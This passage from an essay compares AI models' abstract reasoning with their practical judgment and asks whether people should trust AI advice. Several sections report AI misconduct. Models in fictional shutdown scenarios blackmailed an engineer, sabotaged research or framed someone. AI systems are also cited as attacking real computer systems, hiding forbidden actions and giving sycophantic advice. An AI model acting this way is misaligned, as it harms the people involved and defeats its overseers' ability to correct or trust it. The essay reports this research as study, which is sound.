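Models that work as agents have something like affairs of their own. Claudius would probably have given another shopkeeper the right advice about discounts like the ones it gave, and the shopkeeper might have followed it. This looks like Solomon's paradox, but the cause seems different. Grossmann and Kross found that people reasoned worse about themselves, whereas Claudius reasoned well about its own shop but did not stick to its conclusion. Researchers could check this by giving a model the same shop's records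 twice, once as its own and once as somebody else's.

### Moravec's paradox

The claim that machines reverse the human pattern long predates language models. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. He explained this contrast, now called Moravec's paradox, by pointing out that animals have been evolving to see and move better for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless to us. Abstract reasoning is recent, and we are not very good at it, so a machine has less to match.

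The claim about perception has not held up well. Computers now recognise faces and speech well, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities. The claim about movement has held up better, because people still do the physical work in the shops and cafés that Andon Labs' agents manage. Moravec was also too optimistic about abstract reasoning. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but computers could recognise a cat in a photograph years before they could find proofs of major open conjectures.

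The paradox may also seem stronger than it is because of the examples people choose. People rarely remark that both they and computers can add 2 and 3, or that neither can reliably predict next year's share prices. If we discuss only the tasks on which people and machines differ, machines will seem to be the reverse of people.

Moravec's paradox does not explain the failures of judgment either. Moravec contrasted abstract thought with bodily skill, but ordering gloves does not require hands or eyes. Arranging a permit for outdoor tables and keeping track of its own orders were both office work, but Mona could do only the first.

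### Which description fits best?

Models do not seem to simply reverse the human pattern. If they did, they should be worst at what comes most naturally to people, but they hold conversations, comfort people in distress and recognise many kinds of sarcasm, which most people can do without training. They should also be consistently better at explaining than at acting. Claude Opus 4.5 was better at explaining when it tuned a neural network, but with the compiler, its changes often worked when its explanations were wrong. On the compiler, it was more like Aristotle's experienced man, who knows that a remedy works but not why.

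A better comparison is a doctor who has read every published case report but has never met a patient. She knows more than the theorist in the *Metaphysics*, because she has read about what helped Callias, Socrates and thousands of others. She could weigh the considerations in a written case very well. But the people who wrote the reports had already noticed what mattered, so she has had little practice at noticing it herself. She also cannot know about the pill box in a patient's kitchen unless somebody tells her. This comparison fits most of the evidence about models that give advice.

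It fits the evidence about agents less well. Even with no practice, the doctor would not work out that one drug was best and then immediately prescribe another, as Gemma did with the coloured buttons. She is also less like a model than she seems because, like every human reader, she had some experience of the world before she started reading. She had spent twenty years among families, kitchens and shops before she read her first case report, and she used what she learned there to understand what she read.

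The closest human case may be a patient known as EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. After surgeons removed a tumour and damaged tissue from the front of his brain, he did very well on intelligence tests, and later tests found that he reasoned normally about hypothetical social and moral problems. But he went bankrupt, lost jobs and could spend hours deciding where to eat. Like Claudius, he could often say what somebody should do but managed his own affairs badly. His memory was good, however, whereas Mona's gloves look like a failure of memory, and he did not prove famous conjectures.

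The last of the four descriptions, that models have an uneven profile with no human counterpart, is the safest but also the least informative, because it would fit almost any set of results. Part of it can be made more exact by saying that a model can do better than any human expert on one question and fall below basic everyday competence on the next. The correlations between intelligence and wisdom come from people who nearly all have that competence. Psychologists don't ask whether you need to take the car with you to return it, because almost every adult would get it right, whatever their intelligence. A genius may have only average wisdom, but will very rarely fall below that basic level.

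The well-read doctor is therefore the best comparison for a model that answers questions about a written case. No human comparison works well for a model that has to run a café for months, and "reversed" is the wrong word because its failures don't depend on whether the work is abstract or practical.

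## Why do models have this profile, and can training change it?

Models can prove famous theorems but fail to keep a café stocked with bread. One possible reason is that a computer can grade a proof, while nobody can grade advice about an ageing father until years later, if ever. Other explanations concern what writers leave out of the text that models learn from and what users leave out of their questions.

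### Marking a proof and marking a life

Training with a verifiable reward works by trial and error. The model writes an answer *y* to a problem *x*, and a program gives it a score *r*(*x*, *y*), usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The training procedure then adjusts the model's settings, *θ*, to raise this quantity:

> J(*θ*) = the average of *r*(*x*, *y*) over the training problems *x* and the answers *y* that the model writes with settings *θ*

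With scores of 1 and 0, J is just the share of attempts that pass.

For a proof, developers choose the statement in advance, and a proof checker passes any answer that proves it. If the model makes eight attempts at a theorem and two pass, scoring each pass as 1 and each failure as 0 gives an average of 0.25. A simple version of the training method subtracts this average from each score, which gives +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. It then makes the words of the two successful proofs more likely and those of the six failures less likely, in proportion to these numbers. If all eight attempts fail, every number is zero and the model learns nothing, so developers need problems that it can sometimes solve. They can repeat this with thousands of theorems without anybody reading a proof.

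A computer program gets its score from tests. If the task is to remove duplicates from a list, the tests might run the program on five lists and compare its output with the right answers. A program that just stores those five answers would also pass, so the score is only as reliable as the tests.

Now suppose a model advises a family that their father can go on living alone. He might have a bad fall in two years, or never. If he moves into a care home instead and is safe but miserable, his son and daughter may disagree about whether the move was right. Whatever he does, nobody will find out how the other choice would have gone. Luck also hides the quality of the advice. If he has a 30% chance of a bad fall this year, advice to stay will look right 70% of the time, even if it came from tossing a coin.

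Developers could reduce the effect of luck by following thousands of fathers and counting hospital admissions. But a model trained to keep admissions low might learn to recommend a nursing home for everybody. Developers can also ask people to rate the advice, but the raters have never met the father either. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues) points out that an answer may please a human judge for the wrong reasons.

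Nobody disputes that verifiable rewards work this way, but the claim that their absence explains poor judgment about particular cases is a conjecture. Mathematics also differs from such cases in other ways. For example, a mathematical problem usually comes with everything the solver needs. Some of the failures also happened where a score was available. Gemma's game with the coloured buttons gave an exact reward for every press, and a developer could simulate a shop many times and score it by profit. A better test would train two copies of one model, one on problems with automatic checks and the other on an equal number of personal decisions marked by experts, and compare them on new decisions.

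### What writers leave out

People do not usually write down what their readers can see or already know. A nurse handing over at a bedside might note that a patient is "a bit better today" while both nurses can see that he hasn't touched his lunch. A model trained on the note gets the remark but no information about the untouched lunch. Similarly, hardly anyone writes that you have to take a rental car with you to return it.

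Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that text lacks the gestures, tone of voice and shared situation on which human judgment depends. In their example, somebody in a transcript says, "say that again and see what happens". They think a model might take this for a neutral remark, though a person in the room would hear a threat. Their argument is theoretical, and they did not test models on such transcripts.

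They also make a stronger claim, that models learn only which words tend to follow which, and that more training text will not change this. That is hard to reconcile with the BrainBench results, where longer reasoning made two models much better at recognising sarcasm and hidden requests, even without a tone of voice to go on. Models can evidently work out some of what writers omit. It is also hard to see how a system that had learned only word patterns could prove an open conjecture.

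Gaps in text may still make noticing harder. If so, a model trained on a lot of video should notice more than a similar model trained only on text. Until somebody compares such models, this explanation is also a conjecture.

### Answering when it would be better to ask

Users leave things out as well. A daughter who asks whether her father can live alone may not mention his pill box because she hasn't looked in it. The model can't work out from general knowledge how full the box is, but it could ask her to check.

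There is some evidence that a lack of local facts causes failures. Claudius did much better once it had proper records and had to check prices, but Anthropic also switched to newer models at the time, so the improvement can't be attributed to the records alone.

Kilov and colleagues found that, when asked, models can identify what further information they would need about a case, so the difficulty seems to be recognising that a question is needed. Johnson and colleagues report that models often invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance, and misjudge their own abilities and the strength of their evidence.

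The way developers score answers could produce this habit. Suppose a fact is missing, the model's best guess is right 60% of the time, and asking the user for the fact would let it answer correctly every time. If scoring stops after the model's first reply, guessing scores 0.6 on average and asking scores 0, so training that raises the average score will teach the model to guess. If developers let the conversation continue and score only the final answer, asking scores 1.

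This shows how the habit could arise, but not that it arose this way. Models may also have learned it from textbooks and encyclopedias, which seldom include questions for the reader.

### A theory of wise machines

Johnson and colleagues suggest that these failures share a common source, a lack of wise metacognition, which is the ability to monitor and manage one's own thinking. Their theory starts from what wisdom is for. They write that "if we lived in a textbook, we would not need wisdom," because every problem would have a correct answer and the information needed to find it.

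They define wisdom as a set of abilities for solving intractable problems, those that analytic techniques such as optimization cannot solve. A problem may be intractable because its goals are unclear. For example, the father's safety and his independence have no common scale, and a year in a nursing home might change what he wants. It may also be impossible to list what could happen or say how likely each outcome is, and sometimes finding the best answer would take too much computing. Like Grimm, they leave mathematics out, and give solving tricky integrals as an example of an ability nobody would call wise.

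People use strategies at two levels to deal with intractable problems. Object-level strategies produce possible answers. They include rules of thumb, such as "avoid the worst case", stories about how a situation might unfold, and formal tools such as risk scores. These strategies often conflict. A rule of thumb about safety might support moving the father into a home, while a story about how he would live there might support leaving him where he is.

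Metacognitive strategies manage the object-level ones. They help a person get the information that a strategy needs, choose between strategies that disagree, and check that the result makes sense. Johnson and colleagues name six, which the table applies to the father:

| Strategy | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | Knowing what one does not know | Admitting that nobody has checked whether he takes his pills |
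| Scenario flexibility | Considering different ways things could unfold | Imagining a bad winter as well as a good one |
| Context adaptability | Seeing how this case is like or unlike others | Realising that he has stairs and the neighbour who manages alone does not |
| Epistemic deference | Accepting that somebody else knows better | Believing the carer who sees him every day |
| Perspective seeking | Finding out how others see the situation | Asking him what he wants |
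| Viewpoint balancing | Taking account of conflicting interests | Counting his daughter's exhaustion as well as his wish to stay |

Their own example is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who recognises that a junior colleague knows more than she does about a patient's history. She asks for his view, considers whether it fits this patient, and accepts it. Hayek's expert planners also have more general knowledge than the person on the spot, but they don't know when to consult him.

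Johnson and colleagues doubt that ordinary training produces this ability, because such training scores a model's outputs, not its reasoning. A model could learn to imitate a wise person's decisions without learning how to reach them. They propose first training a model to recognise when a strategy such as humility is right, and then training it to act that way. Alternatively, developers could ask the model for both a strategy and an answer, and reward only the right combination.

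Under both proposals, somebody still has to decide which strategy was right, so the problem of marking advice remains. A model may also name one strategy and use another. Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that models make up explanations that do not match how they reached an answer. But strategies may be easier to mark than outcomes, because experts who cannot agree on whether the father should move might well agree that the model should have asked about his pills.

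They suggest starting with tests based on the social dilemmas that psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people. Researchers would write new, detailed versions so that models could not rely on published ones, and raters would score the reasoning as well as the answer. Some cases should involve decisions the AI itself might face, such as whether to carry out an ethically doubtful request. They add that no test can replace real-world experience, so developers should introduce such systems slowly.

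They also consider the possibility that training will never be enough, "just as no amount of language exposure will get a squirrel to talk". Developers might then have to build new parts into the system, such as a checkpoint that makes it stop and look for more evidence when its confidence is low. Another of their ideas is to have independently trained AI systems challenge each other's conclusions.

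Project Vend gives some support to both ideas, although Anthropic was not testing this theory. The required price check that helped Claudius was a simple checkpoint. Claudius's manager, Seymour Cash, helped much less, but Cash ran on the same model, so it was not the independent critic that Johnson and colleagues recommend.

The theory fits other failures less well. Claudius chose the right strategy when it announced the end of its discounts, but it later relapsed. A monitoring process might have caught the relapse, but a cash register that rejected discount codes would also have prevented it.

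### Judgment in the developers' own documents

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both rely on judgment in cases the rules don't cover. An earlier version of Anthropic's document, which it calls a constitution, was a list of separate principles. Anthropic now thinks that models "need to understand why we want them to behave in certain ways" to judge new situations well. It chose to cultivate "good judgment and sound values that can be applied contextually" rather than rely mainly on clear rules and decision procedures.

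A Lawfare contributor calls the constitution "Aristotelian to its core," identifies this kind of judgment with *phronesis*, and notes that Amanda Askell, who led the work, has a doctorate in moral philosophy. The comparison with Aristotle fits Anthropic's aim better than its method. Anthropic hopes that Claude will understand the relevant considerations well enough to work out for itself any rules Anthropic might have written. Aristotle would probably have liked that aim, but he would not have expected anyone to acquire practical wisdom from a document.

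Anthropic concedes in *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) that no document can anticipate every value that might come up when, for example, a user asks whether to take a new job. Its researchers analysed 300,000 conversations to find out which values Claude expressed, such as warmth or rigour. This analysis can show whether Claude tends to reassure people, but not whether a particular user should have taken the job.

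OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. It now has five main values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". They must still do what people intend and accept human control.

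OpenAI is also wary of too much judgment. In a Model Spec passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it warns that a model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases its users never thought about. It also warns against guessing at a person's real wishes and acting on the guess, because the model would then be deciding for that person. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may suggest that he might regret it, but it should not act as if he had already decided not to send it.

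This is more cautious than Aristotle's account of equity, in which the person correcting a law does what the lawmaker would have done if present. A judge usually has to guess what that is because the lawmaker is absent or dead, whereas a model can often ask the user, who is still in the conversation. An agent working alone overnight is closer to the judge's position.

In Mowshowitz's reading of the two documents, OpenAI's values are still mainly rules of action, whereas Anthropic emphasizes character. He also complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If he is right, the examples share a weakness with many written test cases, where the writer has already made the important facts stand out.

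### Teaching Claude why

Publishing a document does not make a model follow it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which tested ways of training Claude to do so, began with an earlier set of fictional dilemmas in which Claude and other models sometimes did things that were plainly wrong. In one, an AI agent learns that a man called Kyle is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. Their reasoning often acknowledged that this might be blackmail, but gave that fact too little weight and concluded that their assigned goal mattered more.

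The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often each copy did the wrong thing in three such dilemmas, about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. The amounts of training text are in tokens, which are words or fragments of words:

| Additional training | Amount of text | Rate of wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
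| Cases like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with the AI's ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of cases with reasons | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of an AI resisting nearly the same temptation made surprisingly little difference. Adding reasons to the examples helped much more. The researchers got these reasons by telling the model to think carefully about honesty, rules and human authority when it wrote its responses. They then removed these instructions before training on the results.

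The advice examples were less like the test because the user faced the dilemma, and Claude had no tools and took no action. The user would describe a way to achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and Claude would give thoughtful advice. Training on these examples still improved Claude's behaviour when it faced a dilemma itself, with about a twenty-eighth as much text.

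Another disadvantage of training on cases like the test was that it lowered the rate of wrongdoing on the test but not on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The copy trained on advice did best on these audits. Kutasov and colleagues point out that training on the test can be risky because it hides a problem without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

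These results are a striking counterpart to Solomon's paradox, since practice with other people's troubles improved the model's handling of its own.

However, the improvement may have come from revising the advice rather than from giving it. After Claude wrote each piece of advice, it reread the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the advice to fit. When the researchers left out this step, the rate of wrongdoing was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training. They do not describe a similar revision for the training cases that resembled the test. Revising both sets in the same way would make the comparison fairer, and might show that well-explained reasons matter more than whose dilemma it is.

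Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. They worried that a model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it, like Aristotle's beginners, who repeat the phrases of a science. But the models had learned more than the words, since those that remembered the constitution's contents best also tended to blackmail least.

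The models still showed a sign of what Aristotle called a lack of conviction. They gave different answers when asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap. Similarly, a student who can explain what Kantians believe, but answers differently when asked for her own view, has understood Kant without being persuaded.

The experiments also provide better evidence about causes than the explanations based on scores and gaps in text. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools. The researchers think that when it acted as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Adding tool descriptions to the training conversations also made its behaviour in the dilemmas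 improve faster, even though the tools were of no use in those conversations. These results support an explanation of why models may behave well in conversation and badly as agents, at least for moral failures.

### Does better judgment need particulars or reasons?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations of good behaviour alone, and that doing both seems to work best. This can be reconciled with Aristotle's view that judgment grows out of familiarity with particulars, because each piece of advice was about a particular dilemma and explained why one action was better than another. The moral teaching that McDowell describes also combines instances with reasons. Only the documents about the constitution taught mainly general principles.

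The experiments also tested only part of what Aristotle meant by practical wisdom. Jimenez separates having the right goals from knowing how to achieve them in a particular case. A model that blackmails Kyle has the wrong priorities, and training on reasons can evidently help correct them. But Mona had no bad goal when it bought 3,000 gloves, and it might have made the same purchase even after training on the whole constitution.

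Even the moral improvement may be limited. Lindsey (2026), who studies the internal mechanisms of models at Anthropic, warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that training models to behave as people intend, known as alignment training, often generalizes poorly. He reports that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

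This is compatible with the results from May, since training can carry over from advice to a few fictional dilemmas and still fail in situations that nobody thought to test. Kutasov and colleagues say that a score of zero on their tests does not guarantee safety. They also used only mid-sized and small models, and do not know whether the methods will work as well on more capable ones.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a related method, in which a model was trained on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs before its later stages of training. The documents about badly behaved AIs made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. In more realistic conversations and agent tasks, the choice of documents made little difference.

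The experiments may disagree because they used different kinds of later training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived later training by reward, but that training was itself designed to make the model harmless. A long course of reasoning problems is a much harder test, because it does not reinforce what the model learned about character. The documents also differed, so testing this explanation would require using the same documents with both kinds of later training.

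None of these methods gives a model experience in Aristotle's sense. Johnson and colleagues come closer by suggesting that a system regularly stop work to review its past decisions and correct its confidence. That could help a shopkeeper like Claudius, which can compare the prices it set with the money it made. A model that advises families would also need information about what happened to the father.

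## Does skill at abstract reasoning justify trust in an AI's practical advice?

A family that asks a model whether an ageing father should live alone will rarely find out how its advice turned out for other fathers. They may well have heard, though, that AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years, and they may be tempted to trust the model's advice for that reason.

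Many people ask AI models for practical advice and could come to trust it because the models are good at abstract reasoning. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?* describes Anthropic's analysis of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of them, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%.

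### From one answer to the next

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people make this kind of inference. The researchers asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected almost 19,000 of these estimates, using questions from 79 sets that developers use to test models.

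For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. They did when the questions seemed related, and this could mislead them. In one case, people saw that Llama 2, a model from 2023, knew that David Hume based morality on sympathy. This made them more confident that it could say which of two people had done something clearly wrong, one who stuck a knife in a man's heart or one who took away his son's games for skipping school, but the model answered incorrectly.

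A better model can give people worse results, because people choose what to use it for. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic and get right answers every time. The second model is at least as good on every question, but a user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all of mathematics, and will then get wrong answers to single-variable problems.

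The researchers then estimated how well people's expectations would fit eight real models. For each question, they scored a person's confidence *b*, which runs from 0 to 1:

> score = *b* if the model is right, and *α*(1 − *b*) if it is wrong

Here *α* is the weight of a wrong answer relative to a right one. Someone should use the model only when *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*), which is 50% when *α* is 1 and 99% when *α* is 99. With the totals rescaled to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models when *α* was 1 (0.569) and the lowest when *α* was 99 (0.379), below much weaker models.

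This result is striking but fragile. With *α* at 99, the best score was only 0.392, and the researchers sampled 500 pairs of questions, so the order of the models could be partly chance. They also estimated people's confidence with a small language model trained on the survey instead of asking new participants. All eight models are now long out of date. The calculus example doesn't depend on any of this, however, and it describes a real danger with models that can prove theorems but lose track of what they have ordered.

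People seem to expect an AI's abilities to be more even than a person's. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and guess how well an AI system or another person had done. People who got no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions per set and another person to beat them by 0.8. They also expected the AI's results to vary less from topic to topic than another person's. This expectation is nearly the opposite of the truth for a model that can prove a famous conjecture but also make a practical mistake like buying 3,000 rubber gloves.

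Intuition may be a poor guide here. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people project their own choices onto AI about as much as onto other people, but predict other people's choices much more accurately.

In one experiment, people who saw an AI tool fail at easy tasks were hardly more wary of it than people who saw it fail at hard ones. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes how 577 American adults watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, with a reward of 50 cents if it worked. Bids averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen it fail on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, against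 25 for those who had seen it fail on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

All the tasks in that experiment were diagrams, so it cannot show what people infer about an AI's advice from its proofs. The participants also were not especially trusting. Someone who had seen nine successes in ten and expected the same again should have been willing to bid up to 45 cents, though participants also had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so.

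People also often trust AI too little. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) warns that good results on standard tests may lead people to expect good results on untested tasks. But it also cites experiments in which consumers discounted algorithms' advice on anything they considered subjective, even where the algorithms often did better than people. A user might therefore rely too much on a model for help with a tax form, yet give too little weight to its advice about a quarrel.

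### What a correlation would tell us

How much abstract skill tells us about judgment depends on how closely the two go together. The following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose that both abilities follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is *r*. For somebody who scores *s* on abstract skill:

> expected judgment = *r* × *s*
> standard deviation around that = √(1 − *r*²)
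> chance of above-average judgment = Φ(*r* × *s* / √(1 − *r*²))

Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z*. Take somebody who is three standard deviations above average in abstract skill, and let *r* be 0.5. The expected judgment is 1.5, the standard deviation around it is 0.87, and 1.5/0.87 is about 1.73. About 96% of a bell curve lies below that point. The table adds two weaker correlations, and the chance of being in roughly the top 2% for judgment, since most people want more from an adviser than to be above average:

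| Correlation *r* | Expected judgment | Chance of being above average | Chance of being in the top 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 0.15 | 0.45 | 68% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 96% | 28% |

The middle row uses the correlation that psychologists have found between people's intelligence and their rated answers to problems about life.

The calculation does not work for a machine, because a correlation describes how two abilities vary together within a particular group. The people in these studies all grew up in human bodies, among other people, and had to deal with money, illness and relatives whether or not they were good at mathematics. Whatever links the two abilities operates within lives like these, and applying the figure outside the group can give absurd results. Suppose a pocket calculator is 100 standard deviations better than the average person at multiplication. With *r* at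 0.15, the formula predicts that its judgment is 15 standard deviations above average, which would make it far wiser than anyone who has ever lived.

Researchers could instead measure the correlation between mathematical skill and good advice across many models, but the result would depend on what developers were training for that year. If every company trained its models on both proofs and advice, the two abilities would rise together. If one company then trained a model only on proofs, its mathematical skill would be little evidence of how good its advice was.

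A model that is better at abstract reasoning may still give worse practical advice. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked advice from models above the top-voted advice on Reddit, an online forum, but GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. GPT-5 is much better at mathematics, so anyone who chose between the two on that basis would have picked the one whose advice the experts liked less. However, two models from one company cannot establish a correlation, and GPT-4o may have won partly by sounding warmer.

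### Does a good explanation help?

A family can read a model's reasons instead of relying on its reputation, and people find those reasons impressive. In a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues, people rated GPT-4o's moral advice slightly above that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, an expert ethicist who answers readers' letters in the *New York Times*.

The raters in that study were ordinary people who did not know which advice came from a model. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, repeated the comparison with the older GPT-4 and 187 participants, including 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. They chose 20 of Appiah's columns published after GPT-4's release and showed the model one of his replies so that its style would be similar to his. On average, participants found the two sets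 of advice equally useful, but when they had to choose, they preferred GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, which is too few to show a real preference.

In a second experiment, 642 people considered the same letters. Those who saw only the letters said they would rather get advice from an AI in 27% of cases. Those who also read both replies, with labels showing who wrote them, chose the AI's reply 47% of the time. Without the labels, the figure was 54%. The rise from 27% to 47% is hard to interpret because the first group said whom they would rather ask, while the second said which reply was more useful. The difference between 47% and 54% is easier to interpret, and suggests that people still rate advice slightly lower because it comes from a machine.

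These experiments measured whether advice seemed useful to a reader, and nobody checked how things turned out for the letter writers. The writers had also already picked out the facts they thought important. On four of the 20 letters, people became less keen on the AI after reading its reply. One of these letters was about moving unattended beach gear. Appiah told these four writers clearly what to do, while the model's advice was more abstract, much like the planning answers that listed every consideration and then recommended balance.

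Readers notice some bad arguments. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people adopted moral advice from AI less often when its justification was poor. But other faults show only when a reader compares several answers, each of which might be persuasive on its own. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that models facing moral dilemmas favoured inaction even more strongly than people do. The models also had a bias between "yes" and "no" that people did not show, so rewording a question could change the advice.

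Quattrociocchi and colleagues explain that fluent answers persuade because people normally take fluency and confidence as signs that a speaker knows the subject. Jurors in one mock trial, for example, found confident witnesses more credible, and people discounted a witness's confidence only after learning that it was misplaced. These signs are fairly reliable between people, but much less reliable with a model, which can be fluent and confident about almost anything.

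The term "Epistemia" describes a condition in which a user accepts an answer because it sounds plausible, without evaluating whether it is true. The user feels that they know something they have not judged. On this account, the harm occurs even when the answer is correct, because the user still has not judged it.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that people often accept a fluent answer without checking it. But people also accept a dentist's advice without checking it, and few people consider that a crisis. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that a dentist can deserve trust because a dentist forms and revises beliefs, whereas a model cannot because it only continues text. Models' proofs of open conjectures are evidence against this description of models. Even if the description were right, a source without beliefs, such as a thermometer, can still be reliable.

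An explanation of practical advice cannot be checked as fully as a proof. Anyone who can follow a proof can check it without knowing who wrote it. When a model explains why the father should stay at home, his daughter can check whether the reasons support the conclusion, and may spot a false assumption, such as that he takes his pills. But she cannot tell what the model failed to consider unless she thinks of it herself. The explanation may also have little to do with the quality of the advice, as when the compiler changes worked although Claude's account of them was wrong.

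### Experience without demonstrations

Aristotle trusted a different kind of adviser, the experienced person who judges particular cases well but offers no proof. An old neighbour might watch the father climb his front steps and say, "He won't manage another winter there." She may be unable to explain how she knows. If Aristotle is right, the family should listen anyway, because she has watched many neighbours grow old.

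A model, by contrast, can give six well-organized reasons within seconds, but it has never watched anybody climb steps. A family used to judging advice by its reasons will find the model more convincing than the neighbour, and they would be right to if the question were about mathematics. But when the question is about the father, more arguments can't make up for a fact that nobody noticed.

Aristotle's advice has a weakness, though, because many people grow old without learning to judge well, and the research on formulas found that experience made little difference to how well experts predicted. The neighbour's age and confidence are therefore poor evidence that the family should trust her judgment. It would be better evidence if she had said the same about three other people on the street and been right each time. But a model might also pass that test, without any experience in Aristotle's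 sense.

### Reasons to trust a model anyway

A model has no personal stake in the answer, whereas the father's son may want the house and the manager of a care home may have an empty room to fill. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023) mentions a related proposal, that software could improve human judgment because it has no emotions to interfere with its own. Keeping a distance from the problem should also be easier for a model, and distance helped the students who thought about a friend's unfaithful partner instead of their own.

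But a model with no stake in the house can still be biased. *Tailored to you* cites research by Cheng and colleagues finding that advice from several models was more sycophantic than advice from people online. If a daughter's question shows that she hopes to hear "he'll be fine", a model that has learned to please its users may tell her so even if the neighbour, who doesn't need her approval, would not.

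Consistency is another possible advantage, and a large part of why simple formulas beat experts. The evidence about models is mixed. The 2023 study found that ChatGPT's moral advice was inconsistent but still influenced people's judgment, and the bias between "yes" and "no" is also a kind of inconsistency. A user can partly guard against this by asking the same question several times in different words. Consistent advice can also spread harm when it is wrong. A doctor who gives too much weight to falls will send some of her own patients into care too early, but a popular model with the same fault could lead families all over the world to make that mistake.

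A good track record in the same kind of case is a much better reason for trust than either of these. Establishing one takes many cases, but nobody has to settle whether the model understands old age or has practical wisdom. If a model advised 300 similar families without one serious mistake, statisticians could say with 95% confidence that its rate of serious mistakes was below about 1%. After 30 families, they could say only that it was below about 10%. Someone would also have to follow up with every family, decide what counted as a serious mistake, and judge whether this father's case was really like the others. One model's record also does not automatically apply to the model that replaces it.

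Personal finance comes fairly close to this ideal, because money is easy to count. Stanford's business school describes research that simulated what would happen to people who followed AI's financial advice. Most of the simulated people over 30 built up meaningful savings, and many retired with more than $1 million. Of the real people who had written the questions, about 40% had less than $10,000 in savings. In a modest example of noticing what users had left out, 83% of the AI's responses mentioned liquidity, or how quickly people can get at their money, although only 6% of users had raised it.

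The comparison favors the AI because simulated people follow the advice they are given, while real people often know they should save and don't. One of the researchers, de Silva, said that AI "does very well on general principles". The study supports about that much, but it does not show that the advice suited each person's circumstances.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in Britain, some of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. Of these, 75% later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked two weeks after the conversation, and 60% had followed advice even on severe personal problems and high-stakes matters. The advice did not improve their well-being. Two weeks is a short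 time to judge a career change, and GPT-4o is an old model. But people evidently acted on its advice without waiting for a track record that would justify doing so.

Any record of an AI's advice also has to be compared with the user's alternatives. Some users told Claude they were asking it because they could not afford a professional. For them, a model that gives sound general advice may be well worth consulting, even if a good doctor or financial adviser would do better.

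### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

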